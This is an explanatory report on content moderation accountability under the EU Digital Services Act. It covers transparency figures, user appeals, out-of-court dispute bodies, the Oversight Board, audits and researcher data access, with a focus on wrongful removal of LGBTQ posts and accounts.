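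### Reports on government requests

Companies publish separate figures on what governments ask them to remove. Under the EU template, a platform reports how many orders it received from each member state, how many posts those orders covered and how quickly it acted.

Meta's worldwide report instead counts posts that Meta restricted under local law although they did not break its own rules. The total fell from over 35 million in the first half of 2025 to over 27 million in the second half, mainly because automated blocking in Indonesia declined slightly. Such a figure depends more on one country's automated system than on how often governments make requests.

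Meta's method leaves out many of the removals that governments prompt. Suppose a ministry flags 100 posts about gay rights. Meta finds that 70 break its own rules and removes them, blocks another 20 under local law and leaves 10 up. The report on local law would include only the 20. The 70 would count as ordinary enforcement, even if Meta reviewed them only because the ministry flagged them. If a platform's own rules are broader, more of the flagged posts fall into this second group, and the government's role appears smaller.

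Informal government pressure can go unrecorded. The EU template defines a measure as taken on a platform's "own initiative" if neither an order from a member state nor a formal notice of illegal content preceded it. If a minister phones a company and persuades it to lower its threshold for removal, every extra removal fits that definition. Statements of reasons do not fill this gap, because Article 17 does not apply to formal orders and the database has no field for informal requests.

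The Santa Clara Principles would close some of this gap. They ask companies to disclose formal and informal arrangements with officials, and to tell users when a government took part in a decision, even if the company acted under its own rules. They also ask governments to publish their own requests, which would let outsiders compare them with the companies' figures. Meta says its notices are now more specific when it removes content after a formal government report, which helps those users but not users whose content was removed under informal pressure.

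### Objections to disclosure

One objection is that disclosure helps abusers. A spammer who knows which words a filter looks for can avoid them, and someone who knows the threshold can test small changes until a post gets through. This is a good reason to keep some technical details secret, especially in systems that look for child abuse material, but not to hide error rates by subject, since knowing that a classifier wrongly removes 5% of drag photographs would hardly help anyone evade it. The law can also make exceptions, as the DSA does by not requiring statements of reasons for deceptive bulk advertising.

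Disclosure also costs money, which small companies can least afford. The DSA therefore exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets from the periodic reports and the database, unless they run a very large platform. Exempt companies must still give their users reasons. Cost is a weaker objection for large companies, because they already submit millions of statements. But they rely partly on standard phrases, and explaining the decision on each post specifically would cost much more.

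In the United States, companies also argue that disclosure duties violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. When the required information is factual, uncontroversial and about a company's own services, courts usually apply a lenient test from a 1985 case, which asks whether the duty is justified and not unduly burdensome. Florida's 2021 law required platforms to give users a "thorough rationale" for each removal within seven days, with damages of up to $100,000 per claim. A federal appeals court blocked that duty in 2022 as too burdensome, but let most of the law's general disclosure rules stand, including the duty to publish standards. The same year, another appeals court upheld the Texas law's requirements for notices and reports. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent both cases back and told the lower courts to ask whether requiring individual explanations would unduly burden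 expression.

A 2022 California law required large platforms to file reports with the state on how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had acted on in each. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these duties probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to state opinions on contested subjects in the state's terms. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the reporting duties, but the duty to publish terms of service remained.

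The companies' argument has some force, because a state that decides which categories companies must count can also pressure them to remove more in those categories. A hostile state could demand figures on "transgender ideology" for that purpose. The argument is much weaker against a duty to report how many removals a company made under its own rules and how many it reversed, since the company chose those rules.

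This distinction limits what an American legislature could require for LGBTQ speech. A duty to report removals of "LGBTQ content" would closely resemble California's categories. The appeals court suggested that a state might instead require a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining where it drew the line. Outsiders could then judge for themselves what the posts were about, but some would discuss people's surgery or sexuality, and publishing those could do more harm than removing them did.

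## Notice and the right to appeal

Disclosure helps outsiders judge a moderation system, but someone who has lost a post or an account also needs a way to get it back. Suppose a platform suspends a drag performer's account a week before Pride. A fair appeal would give her:

- notice of the rule she supposedly broke and the post that broke it;
- a chance to give context, such as that the slur in a caption is the name of her own show;
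- a reviewer other than the software or person that made the first decision;
- a time limit, because an account that returns after Pride has missed the event;
- repair of the loss, which means restoring the account, erasing the penalty from its record and, in serious cases, paying compensation.

A vague notice makes the other safeguards less useful. A performer might use her appeal to explain a slur when the software had flagged her costume.

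### Complaints to the platform

The DSA gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, about a removal, a suspension, reduced reach or lost income. The platform must reverse a wrong decision "without undue delay", but the DSA does not set a number of days. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone.

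That ban is hard to police, because a human reviewer may do little more than approve a software recommendation every few seconds. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question from the European Parliament, asks the Commission how it enforces the ban and cites research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid (2025) tested how very large platforms handled reports, complaints and out-of-court disputes, and found "serious deficiencies". The test began with reports of illegal content, so its findings apply more to victims of abuse than to people whose own posts were removed.

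Two years after the DSA took full effect, the European Commission counted 165 million decisions that users had appealed to platforms, which had reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of cases. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, between 30% and 40% at Facebook and Instagram, and 9.6% at YouTube. The total includes 2.3 million complaints to Google Shopping, which have little to do with speech and had a reversal rate of 90%.

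### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate, but it can differ greatly from the platform's actual error rate. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and users appeal 1,000 of the removals. Reviewers correctly reverse 500 and correctly uphold the other 500, so the reversal rate is 50%. Based on the appeal figures alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if all 99,000 removals that nobody appealed were right, to 99.5%, if all of them were wrong.

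People who broke no rule are probably more likely to appeal than people who did. Suppose 10% of a platform's 100,000 removals are wrong, and users appeal one in ten of the wrong removals and one in fifty of the correct ones. The platform then receives 1,000 valid appeals and 1,800 invalid ones. If it judges them all correctly, it reverses 36% of the removals that users appeal, which is more than three times its error rate. This is one way Facebook could reverse at least 30% of complaints in the EU even though Meta reports that more than 90% of its removals are correct.

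Reviewers also make mistakes. Meta's reviewers wrongly refused to restore either post by the couple raising money for top surgery, and each refusal lowered the reversal rate. YouTube's low reversal rate could therefore mean that its removals are accurate, that its reviewers are reluctant to overrule them, or that it receives many appeals without merit.

Checking a random sample of removals avoids the bias that comes from studying only the removals users choose to appeal. If independent reviewers find 100 mistakes among 1,000 randomly chosen removals, the error rate for all removals is probably between 8% and 12%.

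### Meta's commitments of November 2026

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It said users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. It also criticized the design of the process for reporting illegal content as potentially "confusing and dissuading". Meta denied breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

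Meta then offered changes, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives the company four months, which means until about 30 March 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists what must change:

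- People who appeal will get a text box for their explanation and can attach up to three files.
- The tool for reporting illegal content must be no more than two clicks away, instead of 11 to 20.
- People who report content will choose from common categories, such as fraud, instead of giving a legal explanation.
- Meta must stop urging people to consult a lawyer before they report something.

Ströbele Romero (2026) explains in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Meta avoided a possible fine by making these commitments. The Commission told her that closing this part of the case did not mean Meta was complying with every rule on reporting, and that it could open new proceedings. The Commission had no proceedings open on Meta's content moderation or complaint handling.

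The couple could have used the text box to explain that their link led to a fundraiser for surgery. The box will help less when a notice cites "human exploitation" without identifying a post, because the user has to guess what to explain. The commitments also set no deadline for a decision. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored wants Meta to disclose who will examine the files and how far software will be involved, and the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Her group logged more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. She told Ströbele Romero that account holders say their attempts to get redress under the DSA have been largely fruitless.

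Easier reporting could also help hostile users report queer accounts. That risk seems modest, since the two-click tool is for illegal content and Facebook has people review nearly all such notices. The benefit to someone trying to report a threat is more certain.

### Out-of-court bodies

An EU user can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform covers the cost. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with it in good faith. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in eight countries. Eder and Russo work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin.

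Few people take a dispute beyond a platform's internal complaint process. Maynard found 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest dispute settlement bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible. It made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 72% of these, the platform had not sent the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. In the rest, it examined the content and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of cases.

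| What the user disputed | Decisions after examining the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post, all rules | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Removal for nudity or sexual activity | 229 | 48% |
| Removal for hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| A post the platform left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Under 150 | 35% |

The default decisions distort the overall figures. Counting them, the Centre ruled against platforms in 88% of cases. Maynard's total for all the bodies, 85.5%, probably reflects missing evidence at least as much as bad moderation. The 59% figure is more informative, though it also covers only disputes that people chose to bring.

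The process can work well when a platform cooperates. In December 2025 a Czech photographer of artistic nudes disputed the removal of a picture from Facebook. Both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

The process mostly fails people who have lost accounts. Individual users sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, of which over 5,000 were eligible. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, or sent only the text of the user's profile. The user then wins by default, but the decision does not reopen her account. The 35% in the table may also be too low for the other suspensions, because platforms may have sent evidence mainly when it supported them.

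Platforms vary greatly in how often they follow the bodies' recommendations. At User Rights, the outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Eder and colleagues also report that complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and below 7% of Meta cases. The European Commission therefore overstated what the bodies do when it described them as "restoring content and accounts" whenever they overturned a decision, since a body can recommend that Meta restore a gay bar's account but cannot force it to.

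### The Oversight Board

Meta must carry out every decision the Oversight Board makes on an individual case. The Board began work in 2020, and Meta funds it through a trust. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can apply to the Board after Meta has rejected their appeal, and the Board chooses which cases to take. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes standard decisions, which examine a post in depth; summary decisions, which cover cases where Meta reverses its original decision after the Board selects them; and expedited decisions, which are for emergencies.

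The Oversight Board offers the average user little chance of a remedy. In 2023 it received almost 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions. It has more influence through its non-binding recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* reports that 74% of its recommendations had been implemented, were in progress or were described by Meta as existing work. Because that figure includes unfinished and existing work, the share that changed anything is probably smaller.

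For its first five years, Meta's Oversight Board reviewed posts but not account closures. It accepted its first case on disabled accounts in late 2025. Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Board had "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another case on disabled accounts on 2 December, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. Any standard the Board sets for account bans could also help gay bars, although this case has nothing to do with sexuality.

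### Regulators and courts

A user can complain to a national regulator that a platform has broken its duties under the DSA, for example by giving no reasons. The regulator may have to pass the complaint to the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for Meta, TikTok and Google. Some regulators handle few cases. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, dealt with 32 complaints in 2025 and referred 11 likely breaches to other countries, according to its *Annual Report on Activities under the Digital Services Act for 2025*. Regulators examine whether a platform's procedures are lawful and do not usually rule on a single account. They are also slow. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and took 31 months to secure the text box.

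Courts can order a platform to act and fine it for every day it refuses. Danny Mekić's case against X showed that an individual user can win, but most people will not sue over a photograph. An organisation with lawyers can do more than an individual user can.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, won such a case against Meta in October 2025, though it concerned the choice of feed rather than removed posts. The DSA entitles users of very large platforms to a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Facebook and Instagram offered one but made it hard to find and kept switching people back. The Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to respect the user's choice. According to Waag, Meta appealed but withdrew nearly all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing. Meta lost again in March 2026, when the appeal court doubled the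 maximum penalty to €10 million.

The judgments matter here because a campaign group got a national court to apply the DSA to Meta without waiting for the Commission. Waag calls the case the first private enforcement of the law, but Mekić had relied on the DSA in an Amsterdam court more than a year earlier. The judgments do not establish that any suspension was unlawful.

### The Dutch demand of May 2026

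On 20 May 2026 the same law firm, Bureau Brandeis, sent Meta a formal demand over the suspension of LGBTQ accounts. It acted for Bits of Freedom, Repro Uncensored and affected organisations including BUTT, Club Church and COC Nederland, the main Dutch LGBTQ association. According to Bits of Freedom's *Letter to Meta*, the groups want Meta to suspend an account only for a very good reason, and only after a person has confirmed that the content broke Meta's rules. They also want Meta to tell each organisation which rule it broke and whether a person or a machine decided, and to name a contact so that users do not have to rely on automated replies.

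NL Times' *Dutch organizations demand that Meta stop blocking LGBTQIA+ accounts* (2026) reports a stricter version, in which a person must find the content "clearly illegal". That condition would stop Meta from suspending anyone for breaking its own rules on lawful nudity.

The letter relies on the DSA, data protection law and Dutch anti-discrimination law. Waag notes that the demands concern procedure more than discrimination, which makes the claim easier to support. The organisations need not prove that Meta treats gay venues worse than others if they can show that Meta gave them no usable reasons.

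Most of the accounts have returned, but at least three of the venues never got an explanation. The coalition has described the demand letter as a step towards a European class action. The letter is not itself a lawsuit, and the return of the accounts did not settle any of its legal claims.

The demand for human confirmation is the hardest to meet. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in half a year. Checking each one for a minute would take 1.8 million hours, roughly the work of 2,000 full-time staff over that period. Most were presumably fake. Meta could more reasonably promise a human check before it closes a long-established account with real followers.

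### Douek's argument about systems

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that lawmakers rely too heavily on individual appeals. Many people picture moderation as a vast court system in which a platform applies rules to one post after another and a higher reviewer corrects the mistakes. Douek thinks this picture is misleading, for these reasons:

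1. Platforms make far too many decisions to give each a careful hearing.
2. The choices that matter most come earlier, when a company designs its software, sets thresholds and decides how many reviewers to hire for each language.
3. An appeal examines one result of those choices and leaves the choices themselves alone.
4. The people who appeal are not typical of everyone affected, so their cases are a poor guide to what is wrong.

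She concludes that regulators should look mainly at how companies design and test their systems, and warns that appeals can make companies look accountable while doing little to hold them accountable.

Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1,000 drag photographs a month, and performers appeal 3% of the removals and win every time. Thirty photographs return and 970 stay down. The next month, the classifier wrongly removes another 1,000. A threshold that halved the mistakes would save 500 photographs every month, including some by performers who never appeal.

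But the 30 performers still need their photographs back. Fixing the threshold next year won't help a bar that lost its account this week, and the improved system will still make 500 mistakes a month. People also have an interest in having someone hear their side and answer it, even if they lose.

Appeals can also help correct the system if the platform learns from them. Eder and colleagues suggest that companies use out-of-court decisions to adjust thresholds and retrain reviewers. Groups can bring many related cases to reveal a pattern. Appeals Centre Europe reports that digiQ, a Slovak association, disputed platforms' decisions to leave up posts, including attacks on Roma and LGBTQ people. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases it could examine. Because digiQ chose the cases, this figure is not the platforms' overall error rate, but engineers can test their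 systems on these Slovak posts.

The Centre's experience also supports Douek's scepticism. It sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from digiQ and two similar groups, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Douek's argument is therefore a good reason to supplement appeals, though a weak one for doing without them. A practical compromise would be to require a platform that loses an appeal to search for similar removals and restore those too. The company could have a person check the other drag photographs that the same classifier had removed with similar scores, whether or not their owners had complained.

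### Who does not appeal

Many people whose posts are removed never challenge the decision. Some receive no notice, while others expect an appeal to fail or decide that a single photograph is not worth the trouble. Language is another barrier, since Appeals Centre Europe considers content in most EU languages but offers its forms in only seven.

Platforms can also suspend the handling of complaints from people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Most may have been justified, because spammers also appeal. But if reviewers keep misreading a drag performer's videos, her repeated complaints could look unfounded. Platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for manifestly unfounded reports, so filing bad reports seems to carry much less risk of suspension than filing bad appeals.

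For some LGBTQ users, an appeal could expose their identity. In 2014 Facebook suspended drag performers and others whose profiles did not use their legal names, and asked for proof of identity. The company apologised that October and later let people explain special circumstances, such as being transgender. A similar problem can arise whenever users must prove that an account is theirs. A transgender woman's passport may show a name she no longer uses, and a sex worker may not want a platform to link her stage name to her legal one.

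Meta's new option to attach files to an appeal has the same drawback. It will let a bar show that it owns its page, which the Commission rightly wanted, but it may also encourage people to upload documents that reveal more than the appeal requires. Taking a dispute beyond Meta can expose private information to more people, since an out-of-court body needs to see the disputed post and a court may need the user's legal name.

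Nobody has measured how many people decide not to appeal for this reason. If closeted users appeal less often than others, wrongful removals of their posts will be under-represented in the appeal figures, and a company that finds errors only through appeals will be slow to notice them.

Platforms could reduce the risk by accepting proof that does not reveal a name, such as a code sent to the email address used to open the account, and by deleting identity documents after the decision. The DSA also lets users authorise a non-profit organisation to exercise their rights for them. A group such as COC Nederland could handle the complaint and correspondence, though the platform would still need to know which account the complaint concerned.

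## Independent audits and access for researchers

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that users contest, and platforms' public reports do not give error rates for LGBTQ subjects. An audit, an examination of a moderation system by someone other than the team that runs it, can look for the mistakes that users don't contest. The term covers very different kinds of work.

### Four kinds of audit

In an outside test, researchers submit matched material and compare the results. Hartmann and colleagues did this by changing "straight" to "gay" in otherwise identical sentences. On a live platform, testers could use matched accounts to post a kiss between two men and an otherwise identical kiss between a man and a woman. Because only one thing differs, they can attribute a consistent gap in the results to it. But platforms may treat new accounts with no followers differently, and the test does not measure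 how often real users lose such posts.

An internal inspection uses the company's records, such as scores, thresholds and reversed decisions. It can measure error rates and trace the cause of a suspension. But the company supplies the data and may replace the model before the inspectors publish.

In a compliance audit, a company pays an outside firm to check whether it meets its legal duties. The auditor can confirm that an appeals process exists and follows the law. A platform could pass the audit and still make mistakes twice as often with drag performers as with other people, if nobody checked for that.

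In a community-led audit, the people a system affects decide what to examine. They may object to the rule itself or recognise a harm that outsiders miss, but they cannot tell from their own experience how common that harm is.

### Risk assessments and yearly audits

The DSA requires compliance audits of very large platforms. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox are now large enough to face the same duties. Each year, these platforms must assess risks from illegal content and risks of harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. The rights include free expression and non-discrimination, so the assessment must cover wrongful removal of LGBTQ speech.

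The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company then has a month to act on any recommendations or explain why it will not.

Auditors can rule against the companies that pay them. According to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had argued that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites. The repeated failure also shows that an auditor cannot make a company change.

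Scott and Jahangir list four topics that run through 12 services' 2026 filings: age checks, generative AI, scams and the EU's guidelines on minors. Over-removal is not among them. Individual companies may still discuss it in their reports, but the DSA does not require them to publish a false-positive rate for any group, and none is known to have published one for LGBTQ speech.

The Commission can reject a poor risk assessment. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly analysed the risk of scam advertisements, although that risk had stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The duty to assess risks also covers discrimination, so the Commission could demand a proper analysis of wrongful removals too.

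### Two routes to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers study these risks themselves. They can apply directly to a platform for public data, such as posts, comments and numbers of likes. Because deleted posts are no longer public, researchers can use this route to study removal only if they were already tracking the account.

The other route covers internal data, which can include moderation records and logs of what users saw, as Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, explain. Only researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can use it. Suppose a university team wants to know whether Instagram wrongly removes more photographs of drag than of other stage shows. Its application would go through these steps:

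1. The team checks whether public data would be enough. Here it would not, because the team needs the deleted photographs.
2. It shows that it belongs to a research organisation, is free of commercial interests, has disclosed its funding and can keep the data secure. It must also show that the study concerns a systemic risk in the EU, that it needs the data for the period requested, and that it will publish the results free of charge.
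3. It applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in its own country or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, because Meta has its EU base in Ireland. The home regulator gives an opinion, but the Irish one decides.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends Meta a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. Meta can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the two sides can try mediation.
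6. The team analyses the data under the agreed safeguards and publishes its findings.

The criteria in the second step come from Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. According to a legal note on Mondaq, researchers can lose access at any time if they break the terms of that access.

### The first year of access to internal data

Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data since the end of October 2025. In an earlier survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers said they planned to apply within a year and expected to make 602 requests, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Regulators had approved none by mid-September, according to notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller,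 which Bruns published as *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe a rejected application for TikTok data in *If at first you don't succeed*. They applied with a colleague on the day the portal opened, requesting data on political content, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal enforcement guidelines. A study of LGBTQ speech would need similar material. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. The team had submitted some documents in a language the regulator did not accept, but it had also failed to justify the data and time periods or to show adequate security.

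Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame for their rejection, since they applied before the regulators had published guidance. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Their rejection is therefore weak evidence that the route cannot work. However, no application has been approved after more than ten months, which suggests that the route is too slow to help a bar whose account Meta suspended this year.

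Researchers also have to request specific data without knowing what a company stores. Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues call this problem a standoff in *The Great Data Standoff*. For example, the drag study would need each photograph's score at the time of removal, but Meta might not keep it. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Weller considers the catalogues superficial so far.

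### Public data and the fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms that forbade collecting it with software. The others concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. X challenged the decision in court.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures also left researchers with partial or unreliable public data. Meta denied breaking the law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In May 2026 the Commission summarised its enforcement on public data, citing the fine on X and commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, but no final decision on Meta or TikTok. Meta's commitments of November 2026 concern reporting and appeals, so the finding on researchers' access appears unresolved.

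X rejects about three-quarters of researchers' applications for public data, while TikTok approves about three-quarters, according to Bruns. But approval does not guarantee useful data. TikTok caps how many posts a researcher can collect each day. This can make it "impossible to study anything at scale", said Duncan Allen of Democracy Reporting International, as quoted in Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*.

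### *Queering the Audits*

Community-led audits do not need a platform's permission. For *Queering the Audits*, the organisation Queer in AI held a 90-minute workshop with 16 queer people at a 2025 machine learning conference. They worked in four groups, each with a different imagined AI system, and spent 30 minutes listing possible harms on a worksheet. The worksheet had categories for harms from content, from people's conduct, from the contacts a system creates or cuts off, and from the terms users must accept. The groups also traced each harm to a stage in building the system.

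Four participants examined software that removes "sexually explicit" images. They thought the most important decision was how to define "sexually explicit", which happens before anyone trains a model. If the company does not publish its definition, users cannot tell whose norms it reflects. The participants also worried that creators would censor themselves and that young queer people would lose contact with others like them. They wanted community members to be able to report wrongful flags and get a prompt answer.

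The workshop produced good questions for an audit but did not measure bias. The scenario stated that the system had "documented disparities" affecting queer creators, so participants started from that assumption. They did not examine any real platform's decisions. All the participants had technical backgrounds in AI or worked on AI policy, and the worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar answers. The organisers acknowledge most of these limits, and add that without a comparison they cannot show that community audits find harms that technical ones miss.

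In *Bound by the Bounty*, Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) asked nine teams at an earlier conference to criticise "bias bounties", audits in which a company invites the public to find faults in its AI and usually decides how serious each fault is. Dennler and colleagues argue that communities should own these audits, because a company could otherwise use them to look responsible while changing little. Community ownership would make it harder to hide a finding, but the community would still need the company's data to measure error rates.

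### A study that could settle the question

Researchers with access to Instagram's records could establish whether it enforces its rules unequally, at least for one rule and one period. They would need both a controlled test and a sample of real decisions.

For the controlled test, researchers would prepare pairs of photographs that differ only in one feature irrelevant to the rule. For example, a dancer could wear the same costume and hold the same pose, once with drag make-up and once without. Instagram would run both photographs through its current software without publishing them, so researchers would not have to post from new accounts, which can look suspicious.

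The researchers would also draw random samples of real posts, including posts that stayed up. Reviewers who know the rule and the community's language would judge each post without seeing Instagram's decision. For a nudity rule, the researchers could also hide the account's name and biography. They could not do so for reclaimed slurs, because that rule depends on who is speaking. Two reviewers would judge each post separately, and the study would report their disagreements, since a post they disagree about is not a clear mistake by Instagram.

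Removals are rare, so the study should sample removed posts and remaining posts separately, then scale up the results. The figures here are invented.

| | Posts about drag | Posts about other stage shows |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Posts removed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Permitted posts among 500 removals checked | 200 | 100 |
| Estimated wrongful removals | 800 | 200 |
| Permitted posts among 500 remaining posts checked | 490 | 490 |
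| Estimated permitted posts still online | 96,040 | 97,020 |
| False-positive rate | 0.83% | 0.21% |

The rate for drag is 800 / (800 + 96,040), about four times the rate for other shows. Reviewers needed to judge only 2,000 posts to find this. If the researchers had drawn 1,000 posts at random from each group, they would have expected about ten wrongful removals in total, too few for a reliable comparison.

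A gap like this would show that the system burdens posts about drag more heavily. If the controlled test also found higher scores for drag make-up, the software would be reacting to drag itself. If it found no difference, the researchers would look for another cause, such as more bare skin or more hostile reports. Neither result would show whether anyone at Meta intended the gap.

A study of suspended accounts could work the same way, as long as it recorded which accounts Meta had linked.

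### Measuring bias without exposing people

Auditors who sort posts by subject don't have to record anyone's sexuality, but they can miss some discrimination. A classifier might wrongly flag a transgender woman's holiday photographs even if she never mentions being transgender. To detect this, auditors have to know or guess which users are LGBTQ. If that information leaked, or a government obtained it, those users could face blackmail, violence or prosecution.

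EU law gives special protection to data about sexual orientation, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data that reveals it indirectly. A company therefore cannot avoid these rules by having software guess users' orientation. One team in Dennler and colleagues' workshop also preferred that users state their own gender, because a company's guess takes that choice away from them.

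| Method | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sort posts by subject | Nobody records users' identities | Misses bias against people who post about other things |
| Ask volunteers for their identity and moderation history | People choose whether to take part | Closeted people may stay away, and people with complaints may be keener to join |
| Have software guess identities | Very little | Wrong guesses, and a dangerous list |
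| Keep identities and moderation records with separate bodies and combine only totals | Neither body can read both sets of data | Technically difficult, and totals for tiny groups can still expose someone |
| Add chance to people's answers | No single answer reveals an identity | Needs many more people |

The last method, randomised response, dates from the 1960s. In one version, each person privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they truthfully answer whether they are LGBTQ. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. If s is the true share of LGBTQ people, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5s + 0.25.

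Suppose researchers survey 10,000 users who wrongly lost a post and 10,000 who did not. If 30% of the first group and 27.5% of the second answer "yes", the estimated LGBTQ shares are 10% and 5%, which would mean LGBTQ people are over-represented among those who wrongly lost posts. Yet only about a quarter of those in the first group who answered "yes" would be LGBTQ. The survey needs about nine times as many people to estimate the first group's share as precisely as a survey with honest direct answers would.

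Police in Russia treat LGBTQ people as extremists, so even a one in four chance could be dangerous, and nobody should run such a survey there. Controlled tests and sorting by subject are the safest way to begin, and they could answer most of the questions about drag, sexual health and surgery. Researchers could then add volunteers in countries where taking part is reasonably safe. Platforms can also collect less personal data, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) recommend as a way to reduce systemic risks.

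### Resistance from platforms

TikTok has argued that loosening its safeguards for researchers could conflict with EU data protection law. The concern is reasonable. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and he passed that data to a political consultancy. But Weller points out that the platforms that distrust researchers also sell data to paying customers. A study of wrongful removal can leave out names, and secure systems can stop researchers from copying photographs.

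Outside tests may need automated data collection (scraping) and fake accounts, which many platforms' terms forbid. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. A company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to stop a study. The German group AlgorithmWatch used data from volunteers to study Instagram's feed, and reported in 2020 that the feed favoured pictures showing bare skin. It ended the project in 2021 after what it described as a threat from Facebook, which said the project broke its terms. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical research on hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted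 to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

### The US visa policy

The US government has also put pressure on researchers. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. Officials were to examine applicants' work on content moderation. In December the government extended the policy to permanent residents, who could face deportation. Poynter (2026) lists five people the department sanctioned, including the founder of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and two leaders of HateAid, the German group that tested how platforms handle complaints.

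The policy reflects a dispute about European regulation. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) accuses the European Commission of trying to suppress speech worldwide, including on "transgender issues". The threat of large fines can push platforms to remove too much. But independent access to moderation records would help test the accusation, because it could show whether platforms wrongly remove gender-critical posts as well as drag photographs.

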